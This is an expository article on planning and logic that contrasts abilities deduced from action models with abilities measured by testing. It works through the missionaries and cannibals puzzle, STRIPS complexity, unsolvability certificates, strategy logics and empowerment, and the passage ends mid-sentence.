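# Deriving what an agent can do from a model of its actions, compared with measuring it by testing

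## What are the two ways of finding out what an agent can do?

There are two ways to support a claim that an agent (a person, a robot, a computer program) can or cannot do something. One is to list the actions available to the agent and what each does, then deduce whether they are enough for the task. The other is to give the agent the task and observe the result. Artificial intelligence research uses both. Planning programs have worked by deduction since the 1960s, while most of what people know about the abilities of language models comes from tests. The two methods can disagree, as a small puzzle shows.

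The puzzle is called missionaries and cannibals. An ancestor of it, about brothers and sisters, appears in a medieval collection that historians usually credit to Alcuin, who died in 804. The computer scientist Saul Amarel made it a standard example in his field in 1968. The rules, as Amarel, in *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions*, sets them out, are these:

- Three missionaries and three cannibals stand on the left bank of a river and want to reach the right bank.
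- They have one boat, which holds two people. Any one or two of the six can row it, and it cannot cross empty.
- Everyone aboard gets out at each landing.
- If cannibals ever outnumber missionaries on either bank or in the boat, they eat them. A place with no missionaries in it is safe, however many cannibals are there.
- The task is to get all six across alive in as few crossings as possible.

The shortest solution takes eleven crossings. It would take nine if the landing rule did not count a cannibal who stayed in the boat as being on the bank.

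One can prove from these rules that the six can cross, or give the puzzle to a solver and see whether it succeeds. Researchers have tested language models this way, mostly on a version with pairs, in which nobody may be near another pair's protector unless their own protector is there too. In the tests of *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), one unsafe arrangement makes the whole attempt count as a failure. The reasoning models (language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer) in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) mostly failed with three or more pairs, although three pairs can provably cross and also need only eleven crossings. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that the same tests included larger groups for which no solution exists, so failures on those groups give no information about the solver.

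### The action model

An *action model* formally describes the states a situation can be in, the actions available in those states, and the preconditions and effects of each action. A *precondition* is something that must be true for the action to be possible. Adding a starting state and a goal creates a problem to solve, and a *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal.

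For the river puzzle, the obvious model tracks each person individually. Six people and a boat, each on one of two banks, make 2⁷ = 128 arrangements. But the rules don't distinguish between members of the same group, so Amarel uses just three numbers (M, C, B), where M and C are the numbers of missionaries and cannibals on the left bank, and B is 1 if the boat is on the left and 0 if it is on the right. The start is (3, 3, 1) and the goal is (0, 0, 0). There are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 triples, and the rule against outnumbering leaves 20 of them.

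The boat move then becomes a single action. To cross from left to right with m missionaries and c cannibals:

- **Preconditions on the boat and its load:** B = 1; 1 ≤ m + c ≤ 2; m ≤ M and c ≤ C.
- **Precondition on the left bank:** M − m = 0, or M − m ≥ C − c.
- **Precondition on the right bank:** 3 − (M − m) = 0, or 3 − (M − m) ≥ 3 − (C − c).
- **Effect:** (M, C, 1) becomes (M − m, C − c, 0).

The crossing back works the same way, with addition in place of subtraction. The list has no condition on outnumbering in the boat, because Amarel proved that the boat is safe if both banks are safe before and after the crossing.

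Five loads fit the boat: one missionary, two missionaries, one cannibal, two cannibals, or one of each. At the start, if one missionary rows off alone, two are left with three cannibals, which violates the condition on the left bank. If two missionaries leave together, only one is left with the three cannibals, which also violates it. The other three loads are possible.

The lone missionary could physically cross, but the cannibals would eat the two missionaries left behind. Amarel calls a move *feasible* if the boat allows it and *permissible* if the safety rule allows it as well. The action above contains only permissible moves, so a deduction that a group "cannot" cross may mean only that it cannot cross without a death. This ambiguity is harmless in a puzzle, but it can matter in other models whose lists of actions leave out the ones the modeler did not want.

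Robot planning soon used much the same format. In *STRIPS*, a planning program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) describe each action (they say "operator") by its name, preconditions and effects. The effects are statements to add to the description of the world and statements to delete from it. If the robot goes from a to b, the program deletes "the robot is at a" and adds "the robot is at b". It assumes that everything else stays the same, which saves a great deal of work. Nilsson and Fikes also distinguish an operator from its routine. The program plans by applying operators to descriptions, while the routine moves the robot. Deduction uses only the operators, so it doesn't show whether a routine has the effects that its operator lists.

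### Derived ability, measured ability and elicitation

A *derived ability* is an ability, or the absence of one, that someone has deduced from an action model. For example, we can deduce that three missionaries and three cannibals can cross the river in a boat for two. We can also deduce an absence, such as the result in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) that, in the version of the puzzle with pairs, four pairs cannot cross in a boat of that size.

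A *measured ability* is an ability that a tester infers from an agent's performance on tests. The tester needs only tasks and a way to score the attempts, not a theory of how the agent works.

*Elicitation* is whatever a tester does to bring out the agent's best performance, such as prompting it, giving it tools or extra computation, or fine-tuning it (training it further on relevant tasks). A person who can't solve the river crossing in their head may well solve it with six coins and a sheet of paper, so a tester who withholds these aids may wrongly report that the person can't solve it.

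### What "can" may mean

Suppose someone says of a solver, "She can get them across." There are at least three claims this could be:

- Some sequence of the available crossings gets everyone to the other side.
- She would succeed if she tried.
- She can do it here and now, with this boat at this river.

An action model by itself shows only that a sequence of actions exists. Amarel calls one state attainable from another if a chain of permissible actions connects them. He notes that the computer scientist John McCarthy had earlier written the same notion as CAN, a relation between two states. This definition doesn't include a solver, so the right bank is attainable from the left whether a mathematician, a toddler, or no one is trying to solve the problem.

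Whether she would solve the puzzle depends on her own abilities. Amarel remarks that the puzzle is trivial for a program that searches exhaustively but rather hard for people, who run out of memory when they try sequences systematically and avoid moves that look like a retreat. They stumble at the sixth crossing, where one missionary and one cannibal have to row back to the bank that everyone is trying to leave. The only alternative is to undo the crossing just made. Even someone who is given a plan may not be able to carry it out. According to *Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus* (2000), whether an agent knows how to execute a plan depends on how much it knows and what inferences it can draw.

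Philosophers have tried to define ability using this "if she tried" condition. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), S has the ability to A if and only if S would A if S tried to A. The same entry separates simple ability from intentional ability. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to roll it, because she did it, but she had no control over the result. Similarly, a solver who moves the boat at random and happens to finish has shown little more than simple ability, which is one reason testers repeat their tests.

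"If she tried" also leaves the circumstances unspecified. *Ability in a Multi-agent Context* (Cholvy, Garion and Saurel, 2006) distinguishes several meanings of "I can open the door". The sentence may express a *generic* ability, meaning that I know what to do to open a door in normal conditions. I can have this ability even if the door is locked, and even if both my arms are broken. The sentence may also express a *specific* ability (the paper's term is "occasional"), meaning that I have the generic ability and the present situation lets me use it, because the door is unlocked and my arms are sound. People also use the sentence to mean only that the door is unlocked, or that they have permission to open it, and neither of these implies an ability.

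Cholvy and colleagues then build specific ability out of parts. In their logic an agent is able to perform an action in a situation if

competent(agent, action) ∧ conditions on the agent ∧ Poss(action),

where ∧ means "and", and Poss is true when the action's preconditions hold. An agent can paint a door if it knows how to paint doors, is not tired, and has paint and a brush. From such pieces they derive results that are less obvious than the pieces. Sanding is tiring, so an agent who can sand and can paint still cannot sand and then paint. Give it a rested colleague who knows how to paint, and the two of them can. In another case the first coat uses up the paint, so the painter keeps the competence and loses the specific ability.

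An ordinary action model contains little of what this formula includes. The paint and the brush are preconditions, which Cholvy and colleagues define without reference to any agent. Tiredness is a fact about the agent, though one could easily add it to the model. But they treat competence as primitive, so a statement such as "John is competent to paint a door" is assumed at the start, and the logic does not cover how anyone came to know it. In practice, people would mostly know it from having seen John paint. So even a theory that derives abilities by logic may need to start from one that was measured.

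### The same actions, different capabilities

For simplicity, Cholvy and colleagues assume that an agent never loses a competence, and they say the assumption is easy to drop. With software one has to drop it, because an update can change what a program achieves. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, distinguish an agent's actions from its capabilities. *Actions* are the choices open to the agent, which it would have even if it had learned nothing yet. *Capabilities* are what its algorithms achieve with those choices through planning or learning. In their example, the player's character in a video game has to defeat a monster called Ganon and leave through a door with a key. The actions are keystrokes, and "defeat Ganon" is a capability. Knowing the keystrokes isn't enough to tell whether a given program has that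 capability, because new algorithms can add or remove it while the keys stay the same.

The river crossing works the same way. A program that loads the boat at random and a program that searches through every sequence have the same five loads to choose from. The random one will nearly always lose a missionary, while the searching one gets everybody across. If one replaces the other, the action model needs no correction because it doesn't describe the program, and every ability derived from it still holds. Test results from before the replacement, however, describe a program that is no longer in use.

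Derivation therefore seems most useful for showing that an agent can't do something. If no sequence of crossings works, then no solver limited to those crossings will find one, however clever it is or however often its makers update it. If some sequence does work, a particular solver still might not find it. But the proof of impossibility applies only if the solver has no other way across. In *Missionaries and Cannibals*, McCarthy imagines a solver who proposes to walk half a mile upstream and cross by a bridge and, when someone objects, replies that nobody said there wasn't one. Convention rules out the bridge in a puzzle, but McCarthy thinks its absence would be only a hypothesis at a real river. So when does a proof about the actions settle a claim about the agent?

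## How is an ability derived from a description of actions and effects?

For a small model, one can derive an ability by searching for a plan that reaches the goal. The search lists every state that a single permissible action leads to from the start, then every new state that a single action leads to from those, and so on. If the goal appears, the actions that led to it form a plan. If the list stops growing before the goal appears, there is no plan. Amarel notes that this is a decision procedure, meaning that it always ends with a yes or a no.

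### Three and three, then four and four

Three missionaries and three cannibals have 20 legal states to move among. This schedule gets them across in eleven crossings:

| Crossing | In the boat | To the | State afterwards (M, C, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | two cannibals | right | (3, 1, 0) |
| 2 | one cannibal | left | (3, 2, 1) |
| 3 | two cannibals | right | (3, 0, 0) |
| 4 | one cannibal | left | (3, 1, 1) |
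| 5 | two missionaries | right | (1, 1, 0) |
| 6 | one of each | left | (2, 2, 1) |
| 7 | two missionaries | right | (0, 2, 0) |
| 8 | one cannibal | left | (0, 3, 1) |
| 9 | two cannibals | right | (0, 1, 0) |
| 10 | one cannibal | left | (0, 2, 1) |
| 11 | two cannibals | right | (0, 0, 0) |

The loads are the same in reverse order. Amarel proved that the puzzle's rules also stay the same if the banks are swapped and time runs backwards. So each state (M, C, B) has a mirror image (3 − M, 3 − C, 1 − B). The sixth crossing, where people tend to get stuck, leads from a state to its mirror image.

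*Variations on the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem* (Spahn and Zeilberger, 2022) describes a program that listed all four shortest solutions in 0.04 seconds. The four differ only in the first two crossings and the last two. The paper also describes a way to learn that a solution exists without finding one. It uses a matrix with a row and a column for every state, and a 1 wherever one crossing leads from the row's state to the column's state. The k-th power of this matrix counts the routes of k crossings between any two states. The entry for the start and the goal is zero until the eleventh power, where it is 4. This proves that the group can cross, but it doesn't show who should be in the boat on each crossing.

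Now add one missionary and one cannibal and keep the same boat. The number of legal states rises to 26, and the search goes like this:

| Crossings made | States not seen before |
|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 4, 1) |
| 1 | (4, 3, 0), (4, 2, 0), (3, 3, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 3, 1) |
| 3 | (4, 1, 0) |
| 4 | (4, 2, 1) |
| 5 | (4, 0, 0), (2, 2, 0) |
| 6 | (4, 1, 1), (3, 3, 1) |
| 7 | none |

The search ends at the two states the group can reach on the sixth crossing. In (4, 1, 1), three cannibals are on the right bank, so any load with a missionary would leave missionaries outnumbered there. The one cannibal on the left bank can cross alone, but that leads back to (4, 0, 0). In (3, 3, 1), one missionary and one cannibal can cross together, which leads back to (2, 2, 0). Every other load leaves missionaries outnumbered on one of the banks.

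The group can reach only the eleven states in the table, and (0, 0, 0) isn't one of them, so four missionaries and four cannibals can't cross. *River Crossing Problems* (Efimova, 2018) reports the same counts. It also finds that another eleven states are connected to the goal and that the remaining four aren't connected to any other state. The eleven states connected to the goal are mirror images of the eleven connected to the start.

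The state (2, 2, 0) in the start's set differs from (2, 2, 1) in the goal's set only in where the boat is. If the boat could drift back empty just once, all eight people could get across, so the proof depends on the rule that somebody has to row.

### Larger boats and the version with couples

The number of missionaries and cannibals who can cross depends on the size of the boat. According to Efimova, a boat for two is enough for up to three of each, a boat for three is enough for up to five of each, and a boat for four is enough for any number. Spahn and Zeilberger give the same limits.

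A search covers only one group size at a time, so a claim about every size needs an argument. Whenever there are missionaries on both banks, each bank must have exactly as many missionaries as cannibals, because extra missionaries on one bank would mean too few on the other. To keep this balance, the boat must also carry equal numbers, and a boat for two or three has room for only one of each. The group makes no progress if that pair crosses and comes back. It makes progress only if all the missionaries still on the left bank can leave in one load.

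Suppose there are n missionaries and n cannibals, and the boat has b seats, where b is 2 or 3. In Efimova's list of reachable states, the best one with the boat on the left still has n − b + 1 missionaries on that bank. They all fit in the boat if n − b + 1 ≤ b, or n ≤ 2b − 1. The limit is therefore three of each for a two-seat boat and five of each for a three-seat boat. A four-seat boat can take two of each over and bring one of each back, so every round trip moves two more people across. Spahn and Zeilberger show that this takes 2n − 3 crossings, so a hundred of each would need 197.

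The version with couples has the same limits. Efimova proved that a solution for couples becomes a solution for missionaries and cannibals if one counts the people instead of naming them, and that the reverse conversion also works. But three couples have 486 shortest solutions, compared with four for the missionaries and cannibals, because with couples it matters which wife or husband is in the boat.

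People took a while to establish the limit for couples. Pressman and Singmaster (1989), in *The jealous husbands and The missionaries and cannibals*, recount that the sixteenth-century mathematician Tartaglia gave a sketchy solution for four couples. Bachet later pointed out that it was wrong, and that four couples can't cross at all. One can refute Tartaglia's solution by following his steps until one of them breaks a rule, but the claim that four couples can't cross covers every possible schedule. That claim holds only for a river without an island. In 1879 De Fontenay showed that four or more couples can cross if there is an island on the way.

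### The general method

The same approach works for any model in the STRIPS format. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, uses a simple version of it, in which a planning problem has four parts:

- P is a finite set of conditions, each of which is either true or false.
- O is a set of operators. A precondition may require a condition to be true or to be false.
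- I is the set of conditions that are true at the start. All the other conditions in P start out false.
- G lists the conditions that must be true, and those that must be false, at the end.

A state is then just the set S of conditions that are true in it. If S meets the preconditions of an operator o, applying o gives

Result(S, o) = (S ∪ add(o)) \ delete(o),

where add(o) is the set of conditions that o makes true, delete(o) is the set that it makes false, and the backslash means "without". In one of Bylander's examples, block C stands on block A. To move C to the table, C must be on A and must have nothing on top of it. The move adds "C is on the table" and "A has nothing on top" and deletes "C is on A".

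PLANSAT is Bylander's name for the question of whether any sequence of operators leads from I to a state that satisfies G. In principle, search can always answer it, because there are only finitely many states. But n conditions allow 2ⁿ states, so a model with 100 conditions has about 10³⁰. The shortest plan can also be very long, though it always has fewer than 2ⁿ steps, because a plan with 2ⁿ or more steps would visit some state twice, and the steps between the two visits could be removed.

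Bylander proved that PLANSAT is *PSPACE-complete*, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class PSPACE. This class contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes.

His proof that PLANSAT needs little memory uses a program that checks whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another. The program tries every possible halfway state and checks each half of the plan in the same way, allowing N/2 steps for each. If N is 2ⁿ, the program halves the number of steps n times, so it needs to remember only about n states at once. It may have to try a huge number of halfway states, but it can reuse the same memory for each.

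To show that PLANSAT is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, he translates computer programs into planning problems. For any program with limited memory, one can write operators that imitate its steps, so that a plan exists exactly when the program accepts its input. A fast general method for PLANSAT would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly. Computer scientists usually assume no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

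The problem can stay hard even when the operators are simple. It remains PSPACE-complete if every operator has at most two preconditions and two effects. If operators can never make a condition false, it becomes NP-complete, which is still believed to be intractable in the worst case. Bylander found fast methods only under severe restrictions, for example if every operator has a single effect and no precondition requires anything to be false. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS_1^1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exact difficulty is still unknown for operators with one precondition and one effect.

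These results are about the worst case. Bylander mentions a result that most PLANSAT problems are easy under certain assumptions about how they arise. One can sometimes prove inability with little computation. If the preconditions and the goal only require conditions to be true, one can ignore everything that the operators make false, so that conditions only accumulate. The set stops growing after at most n additions. If the goal is still out of reach, it is also out of reach in the original model. Reaching the goal this way shows little about the original model, because the plan may depend on a condition that an earlier step would have made false.

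### Checking a proof that no plan exists

When a planning program outputs a plan, anyone can check in the model whether its steps lead to the goal. When the program reports that there is no plan, the user has to trust that it has no bug. In *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017) addressed this by having the planner also output a *certificate*, which is evidence that a separate program can check.

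Their certificate is a set of states. The slides for *Certified Unsolvability in Classical Planning*, by the same three researchers, give the conditions that it has to meet:

- The starting state is in the set.
- No goal state is in the set.
- Every action that is possible in a state of the set leads to a state that is also in the set.

If all three hold, no sequence of actions leads out of the set, so none leads to the goal. The eleven states in the table for four and four are such a set. A reader who doubts the search can check them by trying the five possible loads in each state, for a total of 55 checks.

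The set may also include states that the group can never reach, and this can make it much easier to describe. For four and four, one sentence is enough: *at least three missionaries are on the left bank if the boat is there, and at least two if it is not.* This is true at the start and false at the goal. There are only two legal states where a single crossing might make it false:

- In (3, 3, 1), two missionaries could try to leave together, but one missionary would then be left with three cannibals.
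- In (2, 2, 0), the boat could try to come back with only cannibals in it, but there would then be at least three cannibals on the left with two missionaries.

Both moves are illegal, so the sentence stays true forever and the group never gets across. The sentence is true of 13 legal states. Two of these are unreachable, but including them does not affect the conclusion.

Such a short description doesn't always exist. In *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) note that a certificate of unsolvability can be exponentially long in the worst case, unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are the same, but that certificates like those of Eriksson and colleagues can be short for large classes of problems. In Eriksson and colleagues' experiments, producing certificates added a tolerable amount of work, and checking them was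 feasible.

The checking can also go wrong. Wang and Abdulaziz work on problems in which actions take time and may overlap. They translate these problems into another formalism before certifying anything. A mistake in the translation would make the certificate worthless, so they verified their method with Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking mathematical proofs.

A claim that a plan is the best one also needs a certificate, because it means that no better plan exists. Following the eleven crossings shows that they work, but it doesn't rule out a plan with nine. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) describes a planner that outputs a plan together with a proof that no better one exists.

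### Other agents and uncertain outcomes

So far every action has had exactly one result, and everybody has wanted to get across. Suppose instead that the missionaries choose each load that goes to the right and the cannibals choose each load that comes back, with both still obeying the safety rule. The eleven-crossing plan still exists, but the cannibals can always send back the people who have just arrived, which returns everyone to the starting state. They can do this forever, so the missionaries cannot make the crossing happen.

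What the missionaries lack is a *strategy*, a rule that says what to do in each situation, whatever the environment or other agents do. *Alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL) is a formal language for claims about strategies. In the version of Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski (2017), in *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information*, a model lists the states, the actions open to each agent in each state, and the next state for every combination of the agents' actions. For a group of agents A, the formula

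⟨⟨A⟩⟩F goal

is true in a state q if A has a strategy such that every path that can result from it, starting at q, reaches the goal at some point. The F stands for "now or at some time in the future". There is a similar formula with G in place of F, for things that A can keep true forever.

In the altered river puzzle, ⟨⟨missionaries and cannibals⟩⟩F goal is true at the start and ⟨⟨missionaries⟩⟩F goal is false. One can treat uncertain outcomes the same way by adding an imaginary player who picks the result of each risky action. This standard is strict because it requires success even in very unlikely cases.

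Jamroga and colleagues illustrate the operator with a voter and a coercer. The voter votes for one of two candidates and then either gives the coercer proof of how she voted or refuses to. The coercer then decides whether to punish her. If his strategy is to punish her unless she gives him proof of a vote for candidate 1, he ensures that she either votes for candidate 1 or is punished, so she has no strategy for avoiding both. But he can't ensure that she votes for candidate 1, since she can vote for the other candidate and accept the punishment.

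Working backwards from the goal shows whether a strategy exists. The procedure starts with the set of goal states and repeatedly adds every state in which the agents in A have an action that leads into the set whatever the others do, until there are no more to add. In the altered puzzle, it stops after adding only the states in which everyone still on the left fits into the boat. From any state outside the set, the cannibals can prevent the crossing.

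This calculation takes time proportional to the number of transitions in the model, so it is fast if the states are already written out. If the model is a list of conditions, there may be exponentially many states to write out. The calculation also assumes that the agents always know which state they are in. Jamroga and colleagues are mostly interested in agents that don't, for which the problem is harder, but they still find the simpler calculation useful as an upper bound. If an agent that always knows the state has no strategy, an agent that knows less has none either.

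The mathematician Scott Garrabrant's *Cartesian frames*, which he introduced in 2020, have the same "there is a choice, for all responses" form with almost everything else removed. A frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible environments, and a function that gives the resulting world a · e for each option a and environment e. A set S of worlds is *ensurable* if

there is an a in A such that, for every e in E, a · e is in S.

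For example, a traveler can take the bridge or the ferry, and the weather may be calm or stormy:

| | Calm | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| **Bridge** | across, late | across, late |
| **Ferry** | across, early | stuck |

The traveler can ensure getting across by taking the bridge. They can also ensure not being late by taking the ferry, though they may then get stuck. They can't ensure getting across early, because that depends on the weather.

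A Cartesian frame does not explicitly represent steps, preconditions or time, so to express an ATL claim in one, each option is treated as a complete strategy, each environment as one complete way the others might behave, and each world as a whole history. Then ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F goal is true if the set of histories that reach the goal is ensurable. This makes it easier to compare abilities across very different models, but finding out which options the agent has still requires something like an action model.

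### Empowerment

One can also ask how much an agent can affect what happens, without choosing a goal. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of this, which they called *empowerment*. It treats the agent's actions as a channel that carries information into the future. The empowerment of a state over n steps is the capacity of that channel,

max I(Aⁿ; Sₙ),

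where Aⁿ is the agent's sequence of n actions and Sₙ is what its sensors register afterwards (in simple examples, the state it ends up in). I is the mutual information, which is the number of bits that the result reveals about which sequence the agent chose. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing sequences at random.

If every action has only one possible result in each state and the agent can see the state, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent could be in after n steps. For example, a robot on a three-by-three grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is, in each step. If it moves into a wall, it stays in the same cell.

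| Starting cell | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits |
| Middle of a side | 4 cells, 2.00 bits | 7 cells, 2.81 bits |
| Center | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits |

The robot has the most control over its future position when it starts in the center. If it falls into a hole it can't climb out of, its empowerment is zero, because all its actions have the same result.

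Unlike ATL, empowerment can count an unreliable action as a partial ability. Suppose a robot in a corridor can only step left or right, and the floor is so slippery that it goes the wrong way one time in ten. The robot can't ensure that it ends up on the left, so under ATL it has no ability to do so. Its empowerment is about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit on a dry floor. If it went the wrong way half the time, its empowerment would be zero, even though it could still end up on either side.

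Empowerment is a poor guide to whether an agent can reach a particular goal. The river puzzle starts with three permissible loads, whether there are three or four of each. The empowerment over one step is therefore 1.58 bits in both cases, although only the group with three of each can cross.

### The best possible user of the actions

None of these definitions refers to how a particular agent chooses. A plan exists if *some* sequence works, an ATL formula is true if *some* strategy works, a set is ensurable if *some* option works, and empowerment takes a *maximum* over ways of choosing. Two robots of the same design in the same cell have the same empowerment, even if one is programmed to stand still forever. These methods describe the best possible user of the actions, and a real agent may be far worse. Bylander remarks that no intelligent creature has time to perform intractable computations,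 so in a large model the best possible user may be impossible to build.

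## If a plan exists, is the agent able to carry it out?

Imagine an agent in front of two closed doors. One hides a treasure and the other a monster, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Yves Lespérance, Hector Levesque, Fangzhen Lin and Richard Scherl use this example in *Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus*. They point out that a correct plan exists:

*If the treasure is behind door 1, go through door 1. Otherwise, go through door 2.*

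This plan leads to the treasure wherever it is, but the agent can't follow it without knowing where the treasure is. "Go through the door that leads to the treasure" is also a correct plan, but it is equally useless to an agent that doesn't know which door that is.

If one of the doors has a window, the agent can look through it and then follow the plan. Looking changes only what the agent knows, which a model in the STRIPS format doesn't describe.

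### Knowing that some plan works

Even without a window, the agent knows that one of two simple plans will work: "go through door 1" or "go through door 2". But there is no plan that it knows will work. *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (Knight and Maubert, 2019) describes the same distinction for strategies. An agent may know that some strategy will reach its goal (logicians call this *de dicto* knowledge), or it may know which strategy will (*de re*).

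In logic, the difference is the order of two symbols. Wang (2016), in *Beyond knowing that*, explains how the logician Jaakko Hintikka used this order to analyze questions such as "Who murdered b?" Here K means "the agent knows that", ∃x means "there is an x such that", and M(x, b) means "x murdered b".

- K ∃x M(x, b): the agent knows that somebody murdered b.
- ∃x K M(x, b): there is somebody of whom the agent knows that they murdered b. In other words, the agent knows who did it.

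Hintikka added that a correct description isn't always enough to know who someone is. If someone asks who gave the first speech, "the first speaker" is correct but uninformative. "The door that leads to the treasure" is uninformative in the same way.

### A definition of "can"

Lespérance and his co-authors turn this into a definition of ability. They write Know(φ, s) if φ is true in every situation that an agent in situation s thinks it might be in. They also use an *action selection function* σ, which assigns an action to every situation, so it is a strategy for a single agent. Their first definition is about reaching a goal φ from s by following σ:

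CanGet(φ, σ, s) = ∃s′ ( OnPath(σ, s, s′) ∧ Know(φ, s′) ∧ ∀s\* [ s ≤ s\* < s′ → ∃a Know(σ(now) = a, s\*) ] )

It has three parts:

- **∃s′ OnPath(σ, s, s′):** if the agent starts in s and always does what σ prescribes, it gets to some situation s′, and every action on the way is possible.
- **Know(φ, s′):** in s′, the agent knows that it has reached the goal.
- **∀s\* [ s ≤ s\* < s′ → ∃a Know(σ(now) = a, s\*) ]:** in every situation s\* before s′, there is an action a such that the agent knows that σ prescribes a. The word "now" stands for the situation the agent is in, whichever that is.

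The definition of ability itself is then short:

Can(φ, s) = ∃σ Know(CanGet(φ, σ, now), s)

Here ∃σ comes before Know, so there has to be a particular strategy of which the agent knows that it works.

Without a window, the agent at the doors has no such strategy. If σ prescribes the door with the treasure, the agent doesn't know which door that is. If σ always prescribes door 1, the agent knows what to do, but it meets the monster in one of the two situations it might be in. With a window, σ can prescribe looking first and then choosing the door with the treasure. After looking, the agent knows which door σ prescribes, so Can is true.

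### Felling a tree

The same paper has an example in which one extra action turns a proof of inability into a proof of ability. An agent wants to fell a tree, which will come down after some finite number of chops. The agent doesn't know the number and can't rule out any number, however large. It has two actions:

- *Chop* is possible while the tree is standing, and reduces the number of chops still needed by one.
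- *Sense* is always possible and leaves the tree as it is, but afterwards the agent knows whether the tree is down.

An agent that can both chop and sense can fell the tree. It chops if its last action was *sense* and senses otherwise, until it knows that the tree is down. The agent knows what it did last, so it always knows what to do next. In every situation the agent considers possible, the tree falls after finitely many chops, so this strategy works in all of them.

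Without *sense*, the agent can never rule out that the tree needs one more chop, however often it has chopped. It will therefore never know that the tree is down, and Lespérance and colleagues show that Can is false. In a model that described only the tree, *sense* would have no effects, so adding it would not change what the agent could achieve.

However, a proof that an agent can't *knowingly* do some damage doesn't show that it won't do the damage. An agent that keeps chopping will bring the tree down without knowing that it has. *Can* is false here only because the agent has to know at the end that it has reached the goal. If we dropped that condition, "keep chopping" would be a strategy that the agent knows to work.

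The result also depends on how one defines ability. One definition that seems natural works backwards from the goal, as one can for the river crossing. It starts with the situations where the agent knows that the goal holds, then repeatedly adds those where the agent knows of an action that leads into the set. Lespérance and colleagues found that by this definition the agent can't fell the tree, even if it can sense. Working backwards would reach the starting situation only if there were some number k such that the agent knew k chops were enough. The agent knows that *some* number of chops is enough, but there is no particular number that it knows is enough.

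### Uniform strategies

In ATL, the language for strategies in the previous section, one can represent ignorance by listing which states an agent can't tell apart. A strategy is *uniform* if it prescribes the same action in all states that look the same to the agent. Jamroga and colleagues write this condition as

s(q) = s(q′) whenever q ~ q′,

where s is the agent's strategy and q ~ q′ means that the agent can't distinguish q from q′.

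In their example, a coercer wants a voter to choose candidate 1, and would like to punish her if and only if she votes for candidate 2. But if she refuses to show him proof, he can't tell how she voted, so this strategy isn't uniform and is ruled out. He can punish everyone who refuses, but then he also punishes voters who chose candidate 1 and didn't show him proof.

Even when only uniform strategies count, "the agent has a strategy" can mean two things. *Objective* ability requires a uniform strategy that succeeds from the state the agent is actually in. *Subjective* ability requires one that succeeds from every state the agent thinks it might be in. Suppose the treasure is behind door 1, but the agent thinks it could be behind door 1 or door 2. "Go through door 1" is a uniform strategy that would succeed, so the agent has the objective ability to get the treasure. It doesn't have the subjective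 ability, because the same strategy would fail if the treasure were behind door 2.

The two meanings coincide if the agent knows its starting state. For example, suppose someone hides the treasure after the agent arrives, without letting the agent see where. The agent knows the starting state, but each uniform strategy fails for one of the hiding places, so the agent lacks the ability in both senses.

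Jamroga and colleagues use the subjective meaning, which they call more standard and more relevant to games such as poker and bridge, where a player needs a strategy that wins whatever cards the opponents hold. Neither meaning seems quite right for a thief with a stolen bank card. Some four-digit code works, and "type that code" is a uniform strategy, so every thief has the objective ability to withdraw money, but a thief who doesn't know the code lacks the subjective ability. The bank would like to know the chance of a lucky guess, which is 3 in 10,000 if the machine allows three different guesses at a random code.

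### Finding out whether a uniform strategy exists

Working backwards from the goal doesn't work in general for uniform strategies. Jamroga and colleagues show that the simplest version of this method can find an ability when no uniform strategy exists, and can miss an ability when a uniform strategy does exist.

A game in Dima and Jamroga (2023), in *Computationally Feasible Strategies*, shows why the search is hard. It uses a logical formula such as

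(x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃).

The refuter secretly picks one of the two brackets. The verifier then sets each variable to true or false, and wins if this makes the chosen bracket true. The verifier doesn't know which bracket was picked, so a uniform strategy has to give each variable the same value in either case. To be sure of winning, the verifier needs values that make the whole formula true. Here it is enough to make x₁ and x₃ true. But k variables have 2ᵏ combinations of values, and no known method finds such values quickly for every formula. If the verifier could see which bracket was picked, making one part of it true would be enough to win.

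For agents without memory, the problem can be as hard as PSPACE-complete, depending on the details. For agents that remember everything they have observed, it ranges from EXPTIME-complete (among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time) to *undecidable*, meaning that no program answers every case correctly. According to *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (Alechina and Logan, 2018), the problem is undecidable in ATL for three or more such agents.

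Dima and Jamroga describe a proof of this. Two partners have to report, step by step, what a computer program does to its memory. An opponent chooses which part of the memory they report on, and neither partner can tell exactly what the opponent is checking. Only truthful reports are safe, and the partners can keep giving them forever if and only if the program never halts. A method for deciding whether the partners have a strategy would therefore also decide whether any given program halts, which no method can do.

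Limiting the question avoids this. Alechina and Logan show that the problem becomes decidable if every action uses up some of a resource that cannot be replaced, such as time, battery charge or satellite propellant. A fixed supply then allows only a limited number of steps, so a program can check every possibility. It can find out whether a group of agents could do something within a thousand steps, even though there may be no general way to find out whether they could ever do it.

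### A plan that never fails

Wang (2015), in *A Logic of Knowing How*, sets a stricter standard. The formula Kh(ψ, φ) means that the agent knows how to achieve φ given ψ. It is true if

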